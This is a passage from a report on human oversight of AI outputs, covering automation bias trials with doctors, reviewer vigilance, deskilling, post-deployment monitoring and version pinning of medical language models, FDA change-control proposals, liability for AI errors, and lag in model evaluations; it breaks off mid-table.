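|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 20% | 1.6% |

The improved tool makes a fifth as many errors, but the number that get through falls by only a fifth.

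Checking less can be reasonable when a tool makes fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the minutes spent checking against the time lost if an error is missed. In its example, the reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time later. It is then worth checking for about 12 minutes if the tool errs in 10% of cases, and for about 4 minutes if it errs in 2%. The reviewer catches roughly 92% of the worse tool's errors and 58% of the better tool's, so about 0.85% of the work goes out wrong with either tool. The better tool saves review time, but that share doesn't fall until the tool's own error rate is below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

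A reviewer who trusts the tool too much does worse than one who knows its true error rate. Lijo tested this by having a language model check AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it provides little evidence about how people behave.

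The closest evidence on people comes from hiring. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had 181 professional recruiters each judge 44 job applications for mathematical ability, and told those with an AI tool how accurate it was. Recruiters whose tool was right 85% of the time spent less time on each application than those whose tool was right 75% of the time, and they judged the applicants less accurately. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, not on a plain count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI.

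People are also worse at spotting rare things. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer. In one study they missed more than half when 10% of the images contained a target, and pooling several people's judgements made this worse. If each of three people has a 60% chance of missing an error, a majority of them will miss it about 65% of the time. Letting one objection trigger a closer look would cut that to 22% but cause more false alarms.

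A deployer can plant known errors among the outputs to measure how many its reviewers catch, as airports do when they add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. This also gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. The software must remove any planted error reviewers miss before someone acts on it.

### Which outputs to review

A person can approve every output, handle only the exceptions, or review the overall results later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the last approach works for large volumes of output but reveals harm to individuals late.

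In this invented example, a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong, and each output takes three minutes to review. Software flags 100 outputs, including 16 of the wrong ones. Reviewers catch 20% of errors when errors are rare, but 80% of errors in the flagged outputs, where about one in six is wrong.

| Approach | Outputs reviewed | Time | Errors caught before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 50 hours | 4 of 20 |
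| Review flagged outputs | 100 | 5 hours | About 13 of 20 |
| Review a random sample afterwards | 100 | 5 hours | None |

The ranking depends on the assumed drop in vigilance. Reviewers who stayed alert throughout would catch 16 of the 20 errors by reading everything, though at ten times the cost. When reviewers read only flagged outputs, nobody looks at the four errors the software didn't flag. Reviewing a random sample afterwards prevents none of the 20 errors, but it can reveal what kinds the software fails to flag.

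Combining AI flags with some ordinary review therefore makes sense. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for US food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that met the target fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also did ordinary reviews.

The right time for human review also depends on whether anyone can undo the error. An exam board can correct a mark a week later, but a patient who went home without her blood thinner may have had a stroke by then.

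### Automation bias

Even careful reviewers usually see the model's answer before settling on their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement is reason to reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. Participants corrected fewer mistakes if corrections took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

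Expertise helps human reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

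The clearest trial with a language model took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

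Doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The gap was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. Part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other doctors. The flawed tool was also wrong half the time, which makes it far worse than anything a hospital would knowingly use.

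A later trial tested whether extra information could help doctors question AI advice when it was wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors trained in AI advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal gives a reviewer a reason to suspect a particular answer, though it won't help with errors that all three models share.

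Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which doctors with a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about rare errors, because a few doctors could copy a serious mistake without changing the overall pattern.

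### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may become less competent if a tool does the work for them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination, but switched it off on some days. Without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

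The doctors may have come to depend on the software, but an observational study can't establish that. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for both, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients were assigned at random to an examination without AI. The paper also doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which can affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and other researchers have since reported no loss of skill.

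The study tested software that marks polyps, which is much narrower than a language model, so it can't show how quickly a lawyer who stops reading cases would get worse at it. All 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study also doesn't cover people who learn a job with AI from the start. Trainees may be at greater risk because they could fail to develop the skill at all.

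Some loss of skill can be worth accepting. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with detection software and 36.7% without it. A hospital that always has the software running may still find more adenomas than it did before adopting it, even if its doctors lose some skill. The loss matters when the software is unavailable, or when it misses something the doctor has to notice.

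### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also fail to act on good advice. Officers in the Penda trial ignored many sound alerts, and doctors in the NOHARM study left out good recommendations. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

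*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) examined why people do this. Members of the public judged whether statements were true, with GPT-4o's probability estimates to help them. They gave too little weight to the model's assessments, mainly because they were overconfident in their own. An earlier study found that radiologists, by contrast, judged their own ability well but trusted the AI too little. Training that only warns people about AI's mistakes could therefore make some reviewers worse.

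### The case for removing the reviewer

Reviewers who change correct outputs can introduce more errors than they fix. Suppose a tool gets 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects four of them but wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct ones, which adds about ten errors. The total after review is about 26 errors, compared with 20 without it.

Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern with GPT-4o and used their data to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026.

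| Who decides | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Predicted accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| People, with the AI's assessment | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.9% | 86.7% |

With the newer model, people would decide only 13.9% of the statements and raise accuracy by 0.3 points. Paying someone to review every answer is hard to justify for a task like this.

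Most work in clinics, courts and schools differs from this task. The fact-checkers were amateurs, and the doctors in most of the diagnostic trials worked from written cases that already contained the important facts. A doctor with a real patient can examine him, ask another question or notice that he seems confused. These experiments leave out the information that a human reviewer is best placed to add, so they probably understate what a good reviewer contributes.

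A model may also be confident about cases unlike any in its training data, as the kidney disease classifier was with the Boston patients. A rule that refers only uncertain cases to a person will miss the resulting errors. High average accuracy isn't enough to show that a model can safely handle such cases without review. In Lijo's example, a deployer would have to check 352 consecutive drafts of the same kind of work without finding an error before it could stop checking.

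Accountability is a weaker argument for human review than it first appears. Yang and Xu point out in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* that clinicians remain legally and ethically accountable even when a model's summary hides where its information came from. Having a doctor review the output gives the patient someone to blame, but blaming the doctor is unfair if they had no realistic chance of catching the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets a better test, which is whether someone who understood and could influence the system's behaviour can answer for the result. That person could be the one who chose the tool and set its limits, and need not approve each output.

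The case for removing the human reviewer is strongest where errors are reversible, cases are routine, and a trial in real use shows that reviewers make the results worse. Reminders about missing vaccinations might meet these conditions. Evidence from written cases alone is not enough to justify removing the reviewer from decisions about who goes to prison or which patients go home.

### When oversight protects the tool

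Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that called for oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt, and lets vendors and agencies blame the human reviewer when the tool fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment that supports his concern, in which an algorithm's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them.

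Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then produce evidence that the planned oversight works. This holds the new system to a standard the old one never met, since few courts or schools have measured how often their unaided staff are wrong. But a deployer that uses human review to justify a higher error rate is making a factual claim about its reviewers. A school that relies on teachers to catch wrong marks could test that claim in a week by planting 50 wrong marks and counting how many the teachers correct.

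## Monitoring, model updates and responsibility for errors

Tests done before launch go out of date, so a deployer has to keep checking the system for as long as people use it. For example, a school might plant 50 wrong marks in June to test how well its teachers catch errors. By October, it may have new teachers, a new syllabus and a different model behind the same interface, and the June result may no longer apply. Someone also has to be responsible for the errors that the checks miss.

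### What changes after release

After a model is deployed, the cases it handles, the documents it relies on and the habits of its users all change. A clinic that tested its chatbot in summer will see different cases in its first flu season. If Parliament shortens a notice period, a housing charity's page on evictions becomes wrong the day the change takes effect, and a model that answers from that page will repeat the error. People who at first checked every draft start to skim, and staff ask about drug doses using a tool that was bought for writing letters.

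The developer may replace the model or withdraw it. The supplier may edit the instructions, the search, the filters or the screen, all of which Hall Render lists among the changes that concern the FDA. Performance can also drift when nobody has changed anything. Lenz points out that US quality rules call for a fresh check of a device when its design changes, so a drop in performance alone doesn't trigger one.

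Older medical AI nearly always gets worse after release, as Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*. A sepsis predictor, for example, learns from one set of patients, and later patients gradually differ from them. A general language model isn't trained specifically for sepsis or a particular hospital, so it won't necessarily get worse, but its behaviour with different groups of patients is hard to predict. Kellogg and colleagues expect its performance to vary with prompts, new medical knowledge and the setting.

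### A monitoring cycle

A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge summaries should log, for each one, the documents the model received, the versions of the model and its instructions, the draft, and the doctor's changes. Without the versions, nobody can tell whether a run of errors began with an update. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, which may be too short because a patient may discover an injury years later.

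Doctors then compare a random sample of 200 summaries a month with the full records, which takes 33 hours at ten minutes each. This is enough to estimate how often common faults occur, but it will usually miss rare ones. If 1 summary in 1,000 is severely wrong, a month's sample has an 18% chance (1 − 0.999^200) of including at least one. The hospital would need 15 months of samples for a 95% chance of seeing one, and by then the model would have drafted about 150 severely wrong summaries.

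Reviewers are more likely to find a severe error if software can narrow the search. If it flags 1,000 of the month's summaries, and these include eight of the ten severe errors, reviewing 200 of them gives a better than 80% chance of finding at least one. Part of the sample should still be drawn at random from all the month's summaries, to reveal errors the software misses.

The hospital also reruns a fixed set of test cases at intervals and after every change. It should compare the result for each case with the one from before launch. If the old version got 270 of 300 cases right and the new one gets 276, the update may have fixed 15 cases and broken nine. The nine new errors are particularly dangerous because staff have learned to trust the system on cases like these.

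Someone has to decide in advance which results require action. Suppose 2% of summaries normally leave out something important, so a monthly sample of 200 contains about four. If the hospital investigates whenever reviewers find nine or more, it has about a one in five chance of at least one false alarm a year. But if the true rate doubles to 4%, each sample has only about a 41% chance of triggering an investigation. A lower threshold would catch the doubling sooner but cause more false alarms.

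Staff also need to know who is able at any hour to switch the system off or return it to the last version that passed testing. Returning to an earlier version is possible only if the supplier still offers it. After either step, the hospital should report the incident to the supplier, who can warn other hospitals using the same model.

The FDA is considering three of these steps for makers of generative AI devices, according to Crowell & Moring: repeat benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples, and monitoring for worsening performance. Hospitals and device makers disagree about how much to require. The American Hospital Association (AHA) has asked the FDA for risk-based standards for how vendors and developers evaluate devices after deployment. The endoscope maker Olympus wants manufacturers to monitor AI through their existing quality systems, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA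 to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

### Feedback in a Brussels hospital

Users could do much of this monitoring with little effort by reporting errors as they find them. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a university hospital in Brussels that relied partly on such reports. The hospital's assistant answers questions about a patient from the record, using Qwen3-235B, a downloadable model that the hospital runs on its own server. Users could rate any answer, pick a reason such as "omission" and add a comment. The project team sorted reports as they arrived and reviewed them at monthly meetings.

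In a one-month pilot, 28 senior doctors rated 47 of the assistant's 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it and left 190 ratings, which covered less than 1% of its answers. Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were keener than most staff and rated more because they knew they were in a study.

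The few ratings were also hard to interpret. Doctors in the pilot complained most often about omissions, but a doctor can report an omission only if she already knows the missing fact. One doctor gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had described an eye operation wrongly, so counting thumbs alone would have missed the error. The comments were more useful. In one, a user asked why the assistant never seemed to have pathology reports, and the team traced an omission to pathology results that the hospital's software had not indexed correctly.

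The study did not measure how often the assistant was wrong, and a lack of user feedback is not evidence that its answers were right. Griot and colleagues suggest reviewing a systematic sample of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers. They also propose recording indirect signs of problems, such as how soon a user asks the next question.

People's questions also changed. They asked for possible diagnoses in a quarter of pilot conversations, and for help with clinical decisions in only 11% of later ones. The categories don't match exactly, but a hospital that built its test set from the pilot would probably have given diagnosis too much weight.

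### Monitoring shared capabilities

A hospital may use one model for dozens of tasks, and it can't devote 33 hours of doctors' time a month to monitoring each one. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping the tasks by the capability they share, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts, and monitoring each capability across all the tasks that use it.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from recorded consultations and prepare discharge instructions for patients. Reviewers flag missing information in all three, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. When the hospital pools the flags, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. Adding a step that shortens the input fixes all three tools.

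The benefit depends on whether the tools really share the fault. Suppose reviewers check 200 outputs a month from each of three tools, and each tool normally has a 2% omission rate. The hospital can set a threshold for each tool (ten omissions) or one for the pooled sample (20). Either way, there is about a 2% chance of a false alarm each month. The chances of detecting a real fault in a given month are then:

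| What goes wrong | Separate thresholds | Pooled threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The omission rate doubles in all three tools | 63% | 82% |
| The omission rate doubles in one tool | 28% | 18% |

Pooling monitoring data from three tools makes a fault they all share easier to find, but it makes a fault in only one of them harder to find, because data from the two that are working properly dilute it. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

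The proposal has other weaknesses. There is no agreed list of capabilities, and two summarising tasks may fail for unrelated reasons. The proposal also relies on language models to screen most outputs, and those models need checking too. Staff who write their own prompts for private use may never tell the hospital, so the pooled data may miss their errors. Kellogg and colleagues offer an argument and an illustration, but no hospital has yet shown that the method finds more faults for the same effort.

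They also suggest that hospitals compare results, since many use the same models. Hospitals would have to log their use of AI in the same format, but they wouldn't have to share patient data. The idea would suit law firms and schools equally well, as few of them could detect a rare fault alone.

### Holding the model still

A deployer can prevent one kind of change by version pinning, which means requesting a specific, dated version of a model instead of the newest one. The developer's updates then don't reach users until the deployer has tested them. The Brussels hospital controls its versions completely because it runs the model itself. It tests each candidate on MedQA and its own tasks, then has a group of doctors try it in real clinical work for a fixed period. The hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to give everyone the new model. It can also trace each answer to the version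 that produced it.

A pinned model's training data becomes outdated, and its known faults remain. The developer will eventually withdraw the model, perhaps when the deployer has no time to test a replacement fully. While the model is pinned, the supplier can still change the filters and search software around it.

Most schools and small clinics buy a finished product, so they can't keep it on one version of the model and may not know when the model changes. Hall Render advises companies that depend on someone else's model to check their contracts for version control, notice of updates, audit rights and contingency plans. A deployer can also run the same 50 questions every night and look for a sudden shift in the answers, although ordinary variation between runs will hide small changes.

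### Change plans and master files

Regulators face the same problem, because a device may have changed a year after they authorised it. According to Arnold & Porter, the options under discussion at the FDA range from having manufacturers note changes in their own records to requiring FDA authorisation before each change.

The predetermined change control plan falls between these two. In it, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* stresses that it must make them exactly as planned. The plan has to be part of the original application, so the manufacturer must foresee the changes before it sells the device.

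That works for an older system that the manufacturer retrains on new X-rays every year. It is harder when another company supplies the model. A manufacturer can promise to adopt the next version only if it passes the original tests, but it can't describe how a model that doesn't exist yet will differ. A plan could reasonably cover small changes, such as adding a guideline to the search, and require a new underlying model to go back to the FDA.

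Device makers also know little about the models they build on. The FDA has therefore suggested that model developers voluntarily give it a confidential master file. Hall Render says the file could include training data sources, known failures, results for different patient groups and commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing it. In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in its capsules without giving the recipe to the drug companies that use them.

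Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

Developers have several reasons to stay out. Medical devices are probably a small part of their business, and a commitment about updates would restrict how they manage a model they sell to everyone. A file listing known medical failures could become evidence against them if a court ordered its disclosure. Details of training data are sensitive while authors and publishers are suing AI companies. Developers would also have to revise the file for every new version of the model. The main reason to take part is that device makers may prefer a supplier whose file makes their own applications easier. If too few developers take part, the FDA could make the file a condition for high-risk devices, though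 it might need new legal powers to do so.

### Who answers for an error

The American Medical Association wants to divide responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. Its framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover another's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The association argues that doctors shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of the system is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

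*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association called for laws to put this into effect. Under these laws, doctors who used an AI product as intended would not be liable if it injured a patient. AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that resulted.

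Vaidya reports that provider groups told the FDA in October that the makers of generative AI devices should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate them. This demand covers who must prove that a device works and keep it working, but not who must compensate a patient injured because a hospital used a sound device badly.

Developers have a reasonable case for leaving responsibility with the professional. The doctor can examine the patient, holds the licence and carries insurance, while the developer may not know that the patient exists. US courts use similar reasoning for prescription drugs, where a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. Some software licences already assign responsibility this way. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case about a death after heart screening, the developer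 was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

A drug's label lists the side effects a doctor should look for, but a developer can rarely say which of a model's answers will be wrong. The evidence on human review also suggests that blaming the reviewer prevents few rare errors. Lawyers, for example, are already responsible for everything they sign, yet courts still find invented cases in their filings.

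The association's proposal also has a weak point. Its protection depends on the product being used "as intended", and the developer writes the instructions. If these require the doctor to verify every statement against the record, almost any error that reaches a patient will look like misuse. A law would have to account for what a competent doctor could check in the time available.

### One injury, four parties

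Suppose a 71-year-old woman takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat and spends three weeks in hospital. A model drafts her discharge summary and leaves out the drug. The hospital doctor signs it, her family doctor infers from the omission that the hospital stopped the drug, and a month later she has a stroke.

| Party | What it did | What its share of the blame depends on |
|---|---|---|
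| Model developer | Released an update that drops more details from long records | Whether it tested long inputs and told customers about the change |
| Product company | Adopted the update without repeating its tests | Whether it had promised complete medication lists |
| Hospital | Allowed two minutes per summary and left two earlier complaints unread | Whether ordinary monitoring would have found the fault in time |
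| Doctor | Signed without opening the medication list | Whether she had time to open it |

Under a licence like the one in Alabama, the doctor would probably be responsible for the whole injury. The provider groups' position seems to make the product company responsible, and perhaps the developer. The American Medical Association's proposal would protect the doctor if she had used the tool as intended, and would make the hospital responsible if it had required her to use it.

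It seems fairest to divide the cost according to what each party could have prevented. The doctor could have caught this one omission, but only the companies could have found the fault before it reached any hospital. Only the hospital knew about both the complaints and the two-minute limit. If the medication list was one click away and the doctor had half an hour, her share should be much larger.

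The patient has to prove all this from records that the other parties hold. If the hospital didn't log the model's version, she may be unable to show that the update caused the omission. Where the law allows it, she can recover the full amount from any one liable party and leave that party to claim contributions from the others. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover defects that a manufacturer introduces through updates. They also let a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. These rules would help her against the companies, but she would still have to prove negligence in a claim against the doctor or hospital.

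### When a supplier fails

Someone who wins a lawsuit against a bankrupt start-up may recover nothing, which is a good argument for compulsory insurance. Bankruptcy can also interrupt the service and put users' data up for sale. Even well-known suppliers can fail, as the chatbot company Character.AI did in 2026.

If the supplier of a school's AI tutor went bankrupt, the school would need to recover its pupils' work and prevent their conversations from passing to an unknown third party. The school can put both requirements in the contract, though a bankruptcy court may not enforce every term. Switching to another model takes time because the supplier will have tuned the instructions and filters to the old one, and the school has to repeat its tests.

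Running a downloadable model avoids much of this risk, since nobody can withdraw a copy that the hospital already has. The Brussels hospital's server cost $400,000, though Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models can run on hardware costing less than $50,000. But the hospital also takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do. The Brussels team had to declare the assistant to Belgium's medicines regulator as an in-house medical device. In the stroke example, a hospital running its own model would be responsible for the product company's mistakes as well as its own.

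Staff have to be able to work without the model, whoever supplies it. Kellogg and colleagues warn that a hospital may be unable to switch off a failing model if its staff have lost the skills the model replaced, and recommend that professionals regularly practise high-impact tasks without AI. Doctors could, for example, write their own discharge summaries one day a month, which would also show the hospital how many extra staff it would need during an outage.

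## Can evaluation keep up with the models?

The case for testing a model before relying on it rests on three premises: users can't check most of its outputs, its errors can be severe and shared by all its users, and a high score on a capability test doesn't establish that it is dependable. If these premises hold, a hospital, court or school should not rely on a model for a high-stakes use until it has evidence of how the model performs in that use.

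The premise about checking holds for most patients, tenants and pupils. Experts can check more, though often only by redoing the work.

How much the severity of a model's errors matters depends on the alternative. In NOHARM, doing nothing had more potential for severe harm than following the worst system's advice, so withholding a model from people who have no other help isn't necessarily safer. The premise about capability scores has the best support. In Rabanser and colleagues' agent study, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and in Bean and colleagues' health study, people using chatbots named a relevant condition far less often than the chatbots did alone.

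The conclusion also holds only if the evidence, when it arrives, applies to the model people are using by then, and if waiting for it does less harm than going ahead without it. There are good arguments against both assumptions.

### Studies of superseded models

The best evidence that studies arrive too late comes from medicine. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. They measured evaluation lag, which is how long the newest model named in a study had been out when the study appeared. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

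Only 296 of the records (2.5%) had what the researchers call a trial-grade design. Of these, 208 were observational studies and 84 were randomised controlled trials. Seven of the 678 records on agentic systems, which act with the least supervision, were trial-grade.

Some of the increase in lag is automatic. If researchers keep publishing on a model that its developer has stopped updating, the lag grows by one quarter every quarter. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models, the average lag would have reached nearly 11 quarters. They avoided a little over half of that growth by moving to newer models.

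Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that developers replace a model family every six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. A hospital that insists on a trial of the exact model it will use may never be able to adopt a current one. If it accepts a trial of an older model, it relies on evidence about a different product. Better methods within each study wouldn't solve this problem.

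Randomised trials tested much older models than most other studies did. The median trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper released before peer review). Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that this is mainly because of which models researchers choose, rather than because trials are slow, and that researchers could choose differently. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

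That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The team's software found model names in titles and abstracts, then gave each study the release date of the newest version in that family at the time of publication, regardless of which version the researchers had used. If a developer releases a new version in the same family every six months, a two-year trial of its model can't have a measured lag of more than six months, and a preprint written in a week would get the same figure. The method could therefore hardly have detected slow trials among families still under development. A trial can also end up in the discontinued group because it was slow, since researchers who started in 2023 couldn't choose a model from 2025. Only 22 trials with a measurable lag named a family still under development.

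The 18-month average lag is a rough figure. Using the newest version's date makes the lag look shorter than it is, but other errors make it look longer. The study groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, so it probably counts some trials of later models as trials of a discontinued one if their abstracts mention only the product's name. It could also measure the lag for only about half the records. But even a one-year lag would be longer than the six to nine months before a newer model family appears.

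Nobody seems to have made a similar count for law or education, though evaluations lag behind the models there too. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit was still citing 2024 tests of legal research tools, and the best-known classroom experiment used GPT-4.

### Measurement gets harder too

Even benchmarks that are quicker to run than trials are struggling to keep up with the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's estimates for tasks that mostly involve software. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold during an 18-month trial.

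The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the times recorded for humans could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard for a model. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

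Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Having two specialists each try 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

Tasks that depend on judgement are even harder to evaluate because they have no answer key. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only a few tasks, and METR's Matt Putz said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".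 Much of medicine, law and teaching involves this kind of judgement, such as deciding whether to settle a case.

Models can also perform far better on tests than at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. Models had an 80% success rate on real tasks that were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The chart-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These ratios are rough because the two sets of tasks differ in kind, and Naam is an investor and commentator. But OpenAI also reported a gap in the same direction. A clinic that chooses a model by its benchmark scores should expect a similar gap.

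Outside evaluators may also be unable to publish what they find. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, one of which was that progress is speeding up, which makes the timing problem worse. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

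### Would a newer model fix the fault?

Models several generations newer than GPT-4o probably no longer make many of its mistakes, so it is reasonable to question whether those mistakes should count against them. But progress may be uneven across tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

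Many of the failures in the trials also came from how people used the models. Patients left out symptoms, clinical officers ignored correct alerts, and pupils copied solutions without reading them. An old study can therefore still be useful on how people use models, even if its findings on what models can do are out of date. The ratings below are judgements.

| What an old study measured | How well it carries over to a new model |
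|---|---|
| How often the model is wrong | Poorly |
| Which facts users leave out | Fairly well, unless the new model asks for them |
| How often staff act on its advice | Fairly well, if the screen and workload stay the same |
| How many of its errors reviewers catch | Uncertainly, because people may miss more errors when errors are rare |
| Whether an illness can visibly improve during the follow-up period | Well, because this depends mainly on the illness |

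### What waiting costs

If a tool works, every month of testing leaves some people without its benefits. The delay matters more in a Nairobi clinic where the clinical officer has no senior doctor to ask than in a teaching hospital. Whether it justifies skipping the test depends on how likely the tool is to help and how long the test result stays useful.

In this invented example, a health service treats 10,000 patients a month. The service estimates that a new tool has a 70% chance of preventing four treatment failures per 1,000 patients and a 30% chance of causing four. An 18-month study would show which effect the tool has.

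| Policy | Expected failures prevented over five years |
|---|---|
| Adopt the tool everywhere now, without a study | 960 |
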